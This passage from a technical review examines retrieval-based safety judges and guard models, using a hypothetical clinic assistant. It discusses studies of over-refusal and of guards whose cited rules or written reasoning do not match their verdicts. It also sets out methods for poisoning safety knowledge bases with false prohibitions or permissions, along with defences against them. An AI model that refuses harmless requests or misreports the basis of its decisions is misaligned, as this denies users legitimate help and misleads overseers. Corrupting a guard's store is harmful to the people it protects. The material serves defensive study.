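To reduce these refusals, the researchers compared Llama's internal activity when it answered and when it needlessly refused, then shifted that activity towards the answering pattern as the model wrote. Refusals of harmless questions fell to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen. However, the researchers chose the settings using part of the test set. The results also cover only harmless questions, so they don't show whether the altered models would still refuse harmful ones.

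### What carries over to documents retrieved for judging

The findings on harmful answers apply most directly when the answering model reads the safety entries itself, as in Safety Context Retrieval and RAG-Pref. A stored prohibition discusses the forbidden subject, much as a warning page does. But safety entries can also show the model how to refuse, and both systems reduced successful attacks overall. An entry that permits something on the same subject is more dangerous. If a patient asks for a diagnosis and the search returns an entry allowing general information about diabetes, that entry could have the same effect as a harmless Wikipedia passage.

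A separate judge writes a verdict instead of an answer, so it can't add harmful details from its own knowledge. The tests by She and colleagues and by Sun and Zhang measured verdicts, so they are better evidence about such a judge.

Needless refusals probably carry over more easily, because they arise when harmful text appears beside a harmless request, and a memory of past attacks retrieves such text by design. In the Membrane experiments, one-sided descriptions of attacks greatly increased false refusals, which supports this.

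Neither effect can occur in CaseLaw's vote, because no language model reads the retrieved cases before the verdict. A wrong match there does harm because it is counted in the vote.

### Assessing the remedies

Requiring a minimum similarity, as CaseLaw does, removes entries on unrelated subjects but can't remove the misleading sleep entry. The requirement is still worth having because a single irrelevant passage changed many of the guards' verdicts.

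In reranking, a second model reads the request together with each entry from the first search and reorders the entries, so it could detect that one question is about "my" blood pressure. It has to rank by the rule, because ranking by subject would repeat the original mistake. It can't recover an entry that the first search missed, such as the one about the knee. Sun and Zhang's system combines keyword and embedding search and then reranks the results, but they didn't test it without reranking, so the contribution of reranking is unknown.

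Another option is to store several embeddings for each text instead of one. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections, a single embedding per text would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document first, while a moderate number of smaller ones would be enough. On a benchmark based on these collections, training substantially improved models that use several embeddings per text but only slightly improved those that use one. These results concern search in general, and their value for moderation is untested.

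A relevance check like Membrane's is the most direct fix for the sleep example, provided that the checking model can identify the distinction the policy makes. The main drawback is delay. On difficult science questions, Sun and Zhang found that having a model select the entries raised accuracy from 64.7% to 78.0% but increased the time per answer from 17 to 77 seconds.

Operators can also add safe examples for contrast, but how they combine the verdicts matters. In the ModerationBench tests, which included such examples, Majumdar and colleagues divided the unsafe labels into three groups, queried the model once for each group and kept the most severe label it returned. A false alarm on any one of the three queries was therefore enough to flag a safe post. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of just under 11% per query would produce the 28.7% overall rate they found with the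 nearest examples.

CaseLaw sends unmatched requests to a human, which protects against unfamiliar requests but not against misleading matches. The sleep entry would count as a match, so no one would review the verdict. The clinic could also refer requests whose closest entries have opposite labels. But many ordinary health questions lie near the boundary between those labels, and referring even 5% of requests would give staff 500 messages to read per 10,000. Before referring some of these requests, the assistant could ask whether the patient wants general information or is asking about their own symptoms.

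## Whether the judge follows what it retrieves

Even when a search returns the right entry, the judge may decide from its training instead. Class-RAG tested for this by reversing every label in its library.

### A library with every label reversed

Chen and colleagues swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on the examples in the original library and removed the explanations. They then reran the judge on the CoPro test prompts, which it had classified almost perfectly with the unaltered library. If the judge followed its examples completely, it would now reverse every verdict, and if it ignored them, its verdicts would stay the same.

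| Test prompts | Number | Changed to the opposite verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

Chen and colleagues describe this as a strong ability to follow instructions, but the totals suggest that the judge mostly became stricter and didn't learn the reversed labels. With the reversed library, it called 93% of all prompts unsafe, and its verdicts matched the reversed labels only 54% of the time. A judge that called every prompt unsafe without reading any examples would have matched 47%.

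The researchers attribute the imbalance to Llama 3's safety training, which they say made the model memorise unsafe content. But Class-RAG's training could also explain it. The judge learned from CoPro prompts that paired harmful concepts with the label "unsafe". A harmless prompt has no equally clear sign of safety, so a misleading example may change the judge's verdict more easily. Or the judge may answer "unsafe" when its examples make no sense.

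To test the first explanation, the researchers could train the judge from a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training. If that judge resisted just as much, safety training would not be the cause. The paper doesn't specify whether its starting model had any. Reversing the labels in only one of the two libraries would help test for confusion. A run with correct labels but no explanations would show whether removing the explanations had any effect.

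Studies of reversed labels in other tasks have found conflicting results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, and none learned to apply reversed labels from examples in the prompt. This fits Class-RAG's 54%, but doesn't explain why the resistance was so one-sided. By contrast, every model in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned the reversed labels, even when "hate" and "non-hate" were swapped.

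Training may determine whether a judge follows retrieved labels or its own reading of the content. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a navigation task with "yes" and "no" reversed. Models that only saw examples in their prompts struggled, while models that were also fine-tuned with examples in their prompts did much better. In Class-RAG's training, the labels always agreed with the content, so the judge was never trained to follow a label when the two conflicted.

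### Tightening a policy and loosening it

These results suggest that an operator who edits the store can easily make a judge like Class-RAG's stricter but will struggle to make it more lenient. Suppose the clinic's judge is built from a model trained to refuse medical questions, and the clinic adds entries that permit explanations of how sleep affects blood pressure. At Class-RAG's rates, those entries would let through about 12 of every 100 such questions, while entries forbidding a topic would block nearly all questions about it.

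The real figure for permissions may be higher, because a question about sleep looks less harmful than a prompt about murder. The clinic should test new permissions separately from new prohibitions, since overall accuracy would hide the difference. Even if the judge permits the question, the answering model may have had the same training and refuse it anyway.

Judges that read a written policy seem easier to loosen. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five general-purpose models 200 records of agents' behaviour, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one covering the same risks. Switching policies changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 59% of GPT-5.6-sol's and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Of the 516 changes across all five models, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". So not all language models resist being loosened. However, the researchers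 deliberately included many ambiguous records, so the test doesn't show that these judges would permit something their training treats as clearly harmful.

The judges also changed some verdicts when edits left the policy's meaning intact. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the move changed no more verdicts than a rerun. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and audit times changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly to "unsafe". The clinic should keep the record of who wrote each entry outside the text that the judge reads, and repeat its tests after reformatting the store.

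### Easy to update or hard to corrupt

The reversed library simulates an attack as well as a change of policy, since an attacker might also want the judge to permit what it used to forbid. This creates a conflict:

1. To update a policy, an operator needs the judge to follow a new entry even when its training favours the old verdict.
2. To corrupt the policy, an attacker needs the judge to follow a false entry in the same way.
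3. A false entry can have exactly the same text as a genuine one.
4. A judge that sees only the text must treat identical entries alike.

If a judge always follows its store, an operator can completely update it and an attacker can completely corrupt it. Both are harder if the judge resists its store. Class-RAG's judge would resist most false permissions but follow nearly all false prohibitions, so its resistance offers little protection against someone who wants the clinic's assistant to refuse ordinary questions.

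Some developers train judges to follow the current rules more closely. The training data for *SingGuard* (2026), a guard model, includes the same content under edited rules, such as a rule with a narrower scope or an added exemption, with the label recomputed to match. *AdaGuard* also varies policies and behaviour in training, and its training data lists every rule each example violates. Such training should make updates more reliable, but it should also make false rules more effective.

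One option is to show the judge only vetted entries. This addresses the third premise, because software can check who approved an entry even when its text looks genuine. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which proposes controls for companies' AI agents, recommends specifying the type and provenance of the evidence required for a decision, instead of counting documents. It also links each decision to a digital fingerprint of the policy version, so that an auditor can repeat the decision.

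Vetting the store means trusting its reviewers, who can make mistakes or lose control of their accounts. It also takes time, which reduces the main advantage of an editable store. Vetting doesn't make a resistant judge follow a genuine permission, so the clinic would still need a compliant judge.

*VeriWeave Govern* also recommends keeping prohibitions separate from permissions and giving prohibitions priority. This limits the damage from a false permission, but a single false prohibition overrides every genuine permission on its subject. The clinic would also have to find and remove every old ban on wellness advice before its new permission could take effect.

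Another option is a judge that resists its store only for the gravest harms. The clinic's judge might follow any entry about sleep or diagnosis, but refuse to assist with suicide whatever the store contains. This limits the first premise, because the operator can no longer loosen a few of the rules. The judge must still recognise which requests fall under those rules, and it may miss a disguised one. A fixed limit can also block legitimate work, such as a poison centre's discussion of lethal doses. False entries could still override most of the clinic's rules, such as the one against diagnosis, because those rules don't concern the gravest harms.

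The two options work better together. Vetting can protect the ordinary rules that the clinic needs to change, and a short list of fixed limits can contain the worst results if vetting fails.

### Whether the cited rule is the reason

A judge that follows its store should also be able to cite the entry that decided the case. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document to produce it. A clinic's judge could refuse a request for a diagnosis because of its training alone and then cite the clinic's rule against diagnosis. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and changing the rule might not change the verdict.

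Class-RAG's judge stops before it writes a citation, so the only explanation for its verdict is the set of examples it retrieved. Letting it continue wouldn't show whether it followed those examples, since it would write the citation after the verdict.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues designed a test that a judge can't pass by recognising suspicious content. Each of its 200 groups combines two rules with two situations. In one group, a rule lets a bank use simplified checks on dormant accounts below certain limits.

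| Rule | Personal account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for personal and $5,000 for institutional accounts | violation | allowed |
| Limits of $5,000 for personal and $1,000 for institutional accounts | allowed | violation |

In each group of four cases, every rule and every situation appears once with each verdict, so a judge has to combine the rule with the situation. Random guessing gets all four cases right 6.25% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B got no group completely right when it had to answer in one token. When it reasoned first, it got about 74% of groups completely right, but that figure comes from a sample of only 40 groups. The one-token result raises a concern about Class-RAG, which also answers in one token. However, Class-RAG was trained to use examples, and its task doesn't require comparing numbers.

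The researchers also tested the guard model from *LPG*, which cited the right rule 91% to 95% of the time. Yet only 7.1% of its "unsafe" verdicts changed when they replaced that rule with one that permitted the same situation, compared with 44.5% when they deleted the rule. An auditor who checked only the citations would have thought the guard was applying its policy well.

Identifying a rule and applying it seem to be separate skills. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of models that moderate text and images, the best model scored 69.3 out of 100 at identifying individual rules, but the highest accuracy on pairs of cases with different contexts was 35.4%. LLaVAGuard-7B, a specialised guard, was better than a general-purpose model of the same size at identifying rules (55.9 vs. 47.0) but much worse at working out how they interact (4.7 vs. 25.6).

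Studies of question answering suggest how a model can pick the wrong source. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film, but moved its citation from the actor's biography to the plot of a cartoon. The model moved its citation in this way for 9% to 15% of the cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a set of web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about seven points.

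van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by swapping parts of its internal activity between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents. Its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and could run separately from the process that produced the answer. If a judge works the same way, it might cite a rule about diabetes just because the patient mentioned diabetes. The experiment covered one model and mainly simple factual questions, so this is a possibility to test.

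People don't always agree on the right citation either. When Majumdar and colleagues asked annotators which of two models had cited better policy support for its decision, their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed on 60% of the posts that one model called rude and the other safe.

### When the reasoning and the verdict disagree

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning can then influence the verdict, but it may not. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a violation but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the reasoning finds the content acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". In a case of under-enforcement, the clinic's guard might correctly note that a patient wants a diagnosis and then let the request through.

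To measure this, the researchers had a language model give each output two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well the reasoning applied the policy (*S*ₚ) and one for how well the verdict followed from the reasoning (*S*ᵥ). The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

*S* = *λS*ₚ + (1 − *λ*)*S*ᵥ

where *λ* sets the weight of the first score. On the second scale, 7 to 9 means minor gaps, 4 to 6 a partial contradiction and 1 to 3 a severe one.

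Both failures occurred in a guard fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning examples. The paper's tables give average scores instead of failure rates. An average of 8 could mean that every output had a minor gap, or that a quarter scored 2 and the rest scored 10.

*BEAVER* (2025) tests whether two reasoning models that answer requests follow their own reasoning. It calculates bounds on the probability that an answer will meet a safety requirement, given the reasoning before it. When the models decided in their reasoning to refuse a toxic request, the answer was still rated risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. When the reasoning contained a secure code draft, the rates were 22% and 49%. The test used only ten prompts per task, but it suggests that how often answers depart from the reasoning depends strongly on the task.

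ConsisGuard is trained in two steps intended to close the gap. First, a larger model writes reasoning that connects the policy to the correct verdict, and the guard learns from the examples with high consistency scores. Second, further training aligns the parts of the guard that produce the reasoning with the parts that produce the verdict, using consistent examples as a reference. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter version on harmful prompts.

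| Training | Average F1 | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 69.9 | 8.02 |
| First step only | 81.1 | 9.11 |
| Both steps | 81.6 | 9.39 |

Most of the improvement came from the first step. The second step added 0.28 points of consistency, less than the gap between the two scores the paper reports for the same untrained model (8.02 and 8.39). A guard's verdicts can also match its reasoning more often while it classifies content less well. In another comparison, direct preference optimization scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 to 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.7 to 81.6).

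The score also can't show that the reasoning caused the verdict. A guard that produced its verdict first and then wrote matching reasoning could score 10. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and the answer changes when researchers substitute different reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured only the agreement.

### Changing the entry to test the citation

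An operator can apply the same idea to a store by removing the cited entry and running the request again. *VeriWeave Govern* suggests keeping such checks as regular tests. If removing a piece of evidence changes the decision from "allow" to "review", the decision to allow the action depended partly on that evidence.

The most useful version for the clinic is to replace an entry with its opposite, because the guard from *LPG* looked much better when researchers deleted its rule than when they reversed it. The clinic should run each version several times, since a single changed verdict may be chance. In experiments by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on identical prompts differed 6.8% of the time. An unchanged verdict can also mislead, because another retrieved entry may support the same decision, in which case the clinic would have to change all the supporting entries together.

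Some systems don't need this test to establish the reason for a verdict. In CaseLaw, the counted cases determine the verdict. When ordinary code enforces a rule, as Hong and colleagues recommend, a failed check blocks the action.

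## Poisoned knowledge bases

When a moderation system's verdicts depend on the entries in its knowledge base, anyone who can edit those entries can change the verdicts. Poisoning attacks exploit this, so a defence has to start by controlling who can write to the knowledge base.

### Who can write, and to what end

Entries usually reach a safety store by three routes: staff write them, automated systems such as Membrane learn them from user traffic, or tools such as Deep Policy Research draft rules from web search results. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that also learns from traffic, with minimal human confirmation.

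A false entry can make the judge refuse harmless requests or accept harmful ones. For the clinic, the combinations might look like this:

| Source of the entry | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, or someone using a staff account | An entry bans questions about sleep | An entry permits diagnosis |
| Automated learning from traffic | False complaints teach the store that wellness answers are unsafe | False complaints teach it that refusing a diagnosis was a mistake |
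| Outside web pages | A page presents a stricter rule than the real one | A page presents a forbidden practice as accepted |

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single planted document can make a retrieval system refuse a harmless question. Moving the knowledge into a model's weights doesn't remove the problem. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a filter is retrained on reported attacks, corrupting about 1% of the training data could cause serious errors, either blocking harmless inputs or allowing harmful ones.

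### Incidents in deployed systems

There seems to be no public record of an attack on a deployed moderation knowledge base. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a refusal caused by a false entry looks like any other refusal.

Bad entries can be added by mistake, as in one well-documented case at Meta. The company keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to violate its rules, and automatically removes matching posts. In January 2022, it removed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a user had posted 16 months earlier. The cartoon broke no rule, but Meta had added it to a bank. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal reversed one removal, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. These banks match copies of known images, so they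 are simpler than a store that a judge consults, but one bad entry could do the same damage in either.

Deliberate attacks have occurred in related systems. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 examples of companies trying to plant lasting recommendations in the memories of AI assistants. The examples came from 31 companies, in industries that included health. Their aim was promotion and the targets were not safety knowledge bases, but both cases show that people will try to corrupt a system that learns from its users when they have something to gain.

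### Membrane's poisoning tests

Choi and colleagues built Membrane's memory from 80 clean pairs of requests, then tested two attackers on HarmBench. The first could act only through feedback, so each false entry had to pass through Membrane's normal learning process. The second knew the format of the entries and could write them directly into the store. Each attacker tried to force refusals in one test and acceptance in another, with false entries at rates of 10% and 20%. The last two rows of the table show results with a defence that gives unchecked entries a low weight in the search.

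| Attacker and rate of false entries | Forcing refusals: false refusals | Forcing acceptance: attack success | Forcing acceptance: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback only, 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Feedback only, 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writing, 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writing, 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| Direct writing, 10%, with low weight | 10.0% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
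| Direct writing, 20%, with low weight | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.8% |

At worst, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 32.1%, while attack success never exceeded 2.5%. If those rates applied to all 9,730 of the clinic's harmless requests, refusals would rise from about 1,050 to about 3,120. Choi and colleagues describe the damage as confined to particular topics, so the clinic's assistant might instead stop answering questions about one topic, such as sleep.

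They attribute part of the system's resistance to how rarely the search returned a false entry. The highest rate was 9.2%, and Membrane's relevance check then removed 44% of the false entries returned. But false refusals rose by 21.3 percentage points in the same test, which would be hard to explain if only 9.2% of requests had retrieved a false entry. The 9.2% is probably a share of retrieved entries rather than of requests. With five entries per request, even that low rate could mean that almost half of all requests retrieved a false entry.

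The attacker who wrote entries directly into the knowledge base did more harm than the one who submitted feedback. The search returned their entries at similar rates (9.2% for direct entries and 7.5% for feedback entries), and the relevance check removed more of the direct ones, so the difference probably came from the entries' content. Membrane's own writer drafts any entry that comes from feedback, which gives the feedback attacker less control over the wording.

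### Why the damage took the form of refusals

Choi and colleagues attribute the low attack success to the fact that Membrane's judge uses entries as context and can override them, so a false permission can't dictate the verdict. But the judge can also override a false prohibition, so this doesn't explain why false prohibitions worked much better.

A likely reason for the difference is that the judge's training still lets it recognise a plainly harmful request when a false entry permits it. The judge has less basis for rejecting a false entry that describes a harmless request as an attack, and it may treat refusal as the cautious choice. Chen and colleagues found a similarly one-sided effect when they reversed the labels in Class-RAG's library.

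HarmBench covers harmful requests that most models are trained to refuse, but a general-purpose model may not refuse to offer a diagnosis. A false entry permitting diagnosis could therefore succeed more often at the clinic than these results suggest.

The harmful requests also seem to have been easy to recognise. Only 2.1% got through the clean memory, compared with as many as 22.3% in Membrane's main tests on HarmBench. The published percentages fit a sample of 240 requests. If that was the sample size, the number of successful attacks rose from five to at most six. Six out of 240 is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 5%.

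Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who can write to the store and also knows the judge's instructions. This attacker could design the "allow if" part of an entry to suit those instructions. Choi and colleagues say this threat requires access controls and monitoring beyond what the guard can provide. At the clinic, an employee or contractor who maintains the whole system would have access to both the store and the instructions.

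### Weighting entries by provenance

The defence in the last two rows of the table ranks entries by similarity multiplied by a weight that depends on provenance:

score = similarity × weight

Checked entries have a weight of 1.0 and unchecked ones a weight of 0.1. Suppose an unchecked entry has a similarity of 0.95 to a patient's question and a checked entry has 0.80. The unchecked entry scores 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and the checked one scores 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80, so the checked entry ranks first even though it is a poorer match.

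An unchecked entry will almost never outrank a checked one in Membrane, whatever it contains. Membrane converts the cosine between two embeddings to a scale from 0 to 1:

similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2

An unchecked entry can therefore score at most 0.1. A checked entry with a cosine of 0, which usually means it has little to do with the request, still scores 0.5. If there are enough checked entries to fill the search results, no unchecked ones reach the judge. In the tests, the search returned none of the false entries, and both error rates stayed close to those of the clean memory.

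The main drawback of the low weight is that it also keeps legitimate entries from taking effect until someone checks them. If a nurse notices on Saturday that the assistant is diagnosing rashes and adds an entry to stop it, that entry also scores at most 0.1, so the diagnoses continue until it is checked. The clinic could have a second person on call to approve urgent entries. The system could also send requests that match an urgent entry to staff until someone approves the entry, so that a false entry would create extra work but not cause patients to be refused outright.

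Requiring human checks would hurt automated learning even more, because its advantage is speed. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues let Membrane keep learning while it faced a type of attack missing from its memory. On agent tasks, the persuasion attack PAP succeeded 73.9% of the time against the unchanged memory, but only 34.5% of the time by the end of the run. False refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. If a person had to check every new entry first, PAP's success rate would fall only as fast as the checks were completed.

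Membrane avoids this delay by giving entries from its own learning process full weight (1.0). The tests applied the low weight only to entries written directly into the store, so they don't show whether provenance weighting helps against false feedback. An automatic update keeps the weight of the entry it overwrites, and the planner can delete entries, so false feedback could alter or remove an entry that a person had approved. The clinic should prevent automated learning from changing approved entries and require a person to review whatever that learning proposes.

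### When an approved writer is the attacker

Provenance weighting, which keeps unapproved entries away from the judge, works only if the approval record is accurate and the approved entries are true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) criticises defences that attach a cryptographic signature to each entry. A signature proves that an authorised person or program wrote the entry, but not that its content is correct. If an attacker takes over an authorised program, any false entries it writes will have valid signatures.

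Requiring two people to approve each entry reduces this risk, because an attacker must then deceive or compromise both. It helps less with honest mistakes if both reviewers rely on the same misleading guidance. The clinic could also limit what each account may change. For example, a receptionist's account might propose entries about opening hours, while only a doctor could approve one about diagnosis.

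The system should also use its records of who supplied an entry to decide how much authority the entry has, since the supplier can write anything in the text. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies this principle to the memories of AI agents. It stores a doubtful claim as a record of what a source said, but restricts how the agent can use it. In tests with GPT-5.6-terra, false memories entered the store in 38.0% of attacks. They reached the agent's context in only 1.1% of attacks, compared with 30.2% without a defence, and 2.6% of attacks succeeded. With the older GPT-4o-mini, false memories reached the context in 2.8% of attacks, and 6.2% of attacks succeeded. A moderation store could similarly keep a user's complaint as evidence for a reviewer without treating it as a rule.

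### Judging each entry separately

If false entries still reach the search results, the system can limit the influence of each one. Normally, a judge reads all the retrieved entries together, so a single false entry can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group separately and combines the answers.

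RobustRAG was designed for answering questions, where combining answers is difficult because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version counts the keywords that appear in several answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Moderation is simpler because the possible verdicts are fixed, so software can just count them. Xiang and colleagues use this kind of majority vote to introduce their proof. With one entry per group and up to *k*′ false entries, the verdict can't change if

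votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

where the votes come from the genuine entries that remain in the results.

Suppose the clinic retrieves ten entries and one may be false. If the nine genuine entries produce six votes to refuse and three to allow, the false entry can at most make the result 6–4, and the request is still refused. If they split 5–4, the false entry could produce a tie, so there is no guarantee. The proof holds whatever the false entry says, but it assumes that at most *k*′ of the retrieved entries are false, so it doesn't help if someone can fill the search results with false entries. It also guarantees only that false entries can't change the verdict, which may still be wrong if the genuine entries mislead the judge.

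On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues, who mainly assumed that one passage in ten was false, could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions. When they tested the method against two known attacks, it cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

CaseLaw already has a similar structure, because each retrieved case contributes one vote and no model reads the cases together. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) proves that majority votes among nearest neighbours can withstand a limited number of poisoned examples, and more when the gap between the top two labels is larger. In a vote of 16, one false case can add a vote to the losing side and displace a genuine case from the winning side. A 10–6 result survives one false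 case but could become an 8–8 tie with two. CaseLaw's thresholds complicate this, since a case below its threshold can't vote. The clinic should calculate each threshold itself rather than accept one from the person submitting the case.

Judging each entry separately has a serious drawback when the entries are written rules, because a judge that sees a prohibition without its exception will vote to refuse. Each entry therefore needs to contain both. Ten separate judgments also require ten model calls.

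### Successors to RobustRAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) says that RobustRAG loses useful information when it reduces answers to keywords or word probabilities. Like RobustRAG, its method starts with a separate answer from each document, but it uses a second model to find answers that contradict each other. The method then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. Finally, the main model reads the chosen documents together.

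*RAGSentinel* (2026) instead removes documents whose embeddings lie far from those of the majority. The table compares the guarantees.

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, from Xiang and colleagues | False entries can't change the verdict | The margin among genuine entries exceeds the number of false ones |
| Largest consistent set, from Shen and colleagues | The chosen set almost certainly contains no false document when the search returns enough documents | At most one fifth are false, and the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes |
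| *RAGSentinel* | The method recovers a majority-sized set with no false documents | Most documents are genuine, and false ones lie apart from them in the embedding space |

The proof by Shen and colleagues makes a demanding assumption about the detector. If the search returns ten documents and two are false, the detector must report a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time, and this limit becomes stricter as the number of documents grows. The detector they used had an overall error rate of about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These rates include other kinds of error, so they don't show that the condition fails, but they give little confidence that it holds.

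When there are only two possible verdicts, ordinary code can detect every contradiction between entries. The largest consistent set is all the entries on the majority side, so the method becomes a majority vote with a different rule for ties. But genuine entries can also disagree. Safety stores often include harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, to prevent false refusals, and the method would discard a correct exception whenever more entries opposed it than supported it.

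Shen and colleagues also assume that attackers find it harder to corrupt the highest-ranked documents. This is plausible for web search, whose operators have spent decades resisting manipulation. It doesn't hold in a safety store ranked by similarity, since a false entry can be the closest match. The clinic could break ties by provenance instead.

*RAGSentinel* has a related problem. A false permission can differ from a genuine prohibition by only a word or two, so their embeddings may lie close together, while a genuine exception may lie further from both. Another method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), combines the embeddings of small subsets of the retrieved texts. By default, its tests use eight texts with one poisoned, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a store where an attacker can add many entries.

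### Limits on near-duplicates

Every defence that relies on a majority must prevent one source from creating that majority. Membrane rejects a new entry if its cosine distance from an existing one is below 0.15. This helps only if the false entries are that similar to one another, and reworded versions may not be.

The same rule can block a genuine correction. A false entry and its correction may differ by a single word, and the software will then reject whichever arrives second. The clinic should have a person review rejected entries whose label differs from the existing entry's label.

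After a search, *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicate documents, groups the rest by meaning and discards suspicious groups. This needs no extra model calls, but it isn't guaranteed to catch a small number of false documents, which may leave no visible pattern. It can also discard genuine documents that agree closely, so a clinic with several similar entries on chest pain could lose important rules.

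*ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence that checks for overlapping wording within each group of documents, to avoid discarding clean documents along with a poisoned one. It resolves remaining conflicts by comparing the documents with what the model learned in training. This makes sense for facts, but a model can't learn from its training what one clinic has decided to permit. Settling conflicts this way would bring back the verdicts that the knowledge base was meant to change.

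For automated learning, Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Both measures limit the influence of one account, but an attacker with many accounts can get around them. Many accounts are often easy to obtain on a large public platform, and harder to obtain at a clinic that verifies its patients' identities.

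### Finding and deleting a bad entry

Once someone finds a false entry in a store, deleting it stops it from affecting later verdicts, which is an advantage over trained weights. To find it, the operator needs a log of which entries the judge received for each request, including their versions and authors. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this kind of tracing as a separate stage of defence. The log lets the clinic identify every request that an entry may have affected, as long as attackers can't edit the log as well. The clinic should archive a copy of each entry it deletes, or it will lose the evidence it needs to find related entries.

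Appeals can direct reviewers to the entry that caused a mistake. After the cartoon case, Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* described alerts for sudden rises in appeals and an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of entries after a small number of successful appeals. For some established banks, teams pull entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review. Meta also moves harmless content to "ignore" banks to keep the same mistake from recurring. It declined to publish error rates for each bank, so outsiders can't tell how well these measures work.

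Attackers could exploit a circuit breaker by filing false appeals to suspend a genuine prohibition. Bursztein warns against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly and recommends checking whether it is authentic and combining it with other signals. Similarly, the clinic could count only appeals that its staff have upheld towards a suspension.

Appeals mostly reveal false prohibitions, because a patient who is refused an answer about sleep may complain, while one who receives a forbidden diagnosis may be satisfied. The clinic therefore has to test for false permissions. Bursztein recommends keeping a fixed set of attacks and normal examples that a new classifier must handle correctly before release, and comparing its decisions with the previous version's. The clinic could run both checks after every change to its store. They will catch a false permission only if the test requests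 include its subject, so the set needs examples for every rule the clinic considers essential.

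## Outdated safety knowledge

A store can also produce wrong verdicts when nobody has attacked it, because correct entries go out of date. Like poisoning, outdated entries cause needless refusals and answers that the clinic no longer permits. Access controls don't prevent this, since the clinic's own staff wrote the entries.

### How entries go out of date

If the clinic monitored refusals, complaints, similarity scores and requests that match no entry, it would detect some kinds of outdated knowledge but miss others.

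| What went wrong | Example | Likely sign in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The policy changed | A new doctor lets the assistant explain test results, but old entries still refuse | Complaints about refusals |
| The world changed | An entry permits instructions for a blood pressure monitor that its maker has since recalled | None |
| Attackers changed | Patients find that the assistant will diagnose symptoms presented as a quiz question | Usually none |
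| The old decision was wrong | A nurse marked a harmless question about salt as "refuse" | Complaints that staff uphold |
| The embedding model changed | A supplier replaces the model, so new requests no longer match old entries | A sudden shift in similarity scores |

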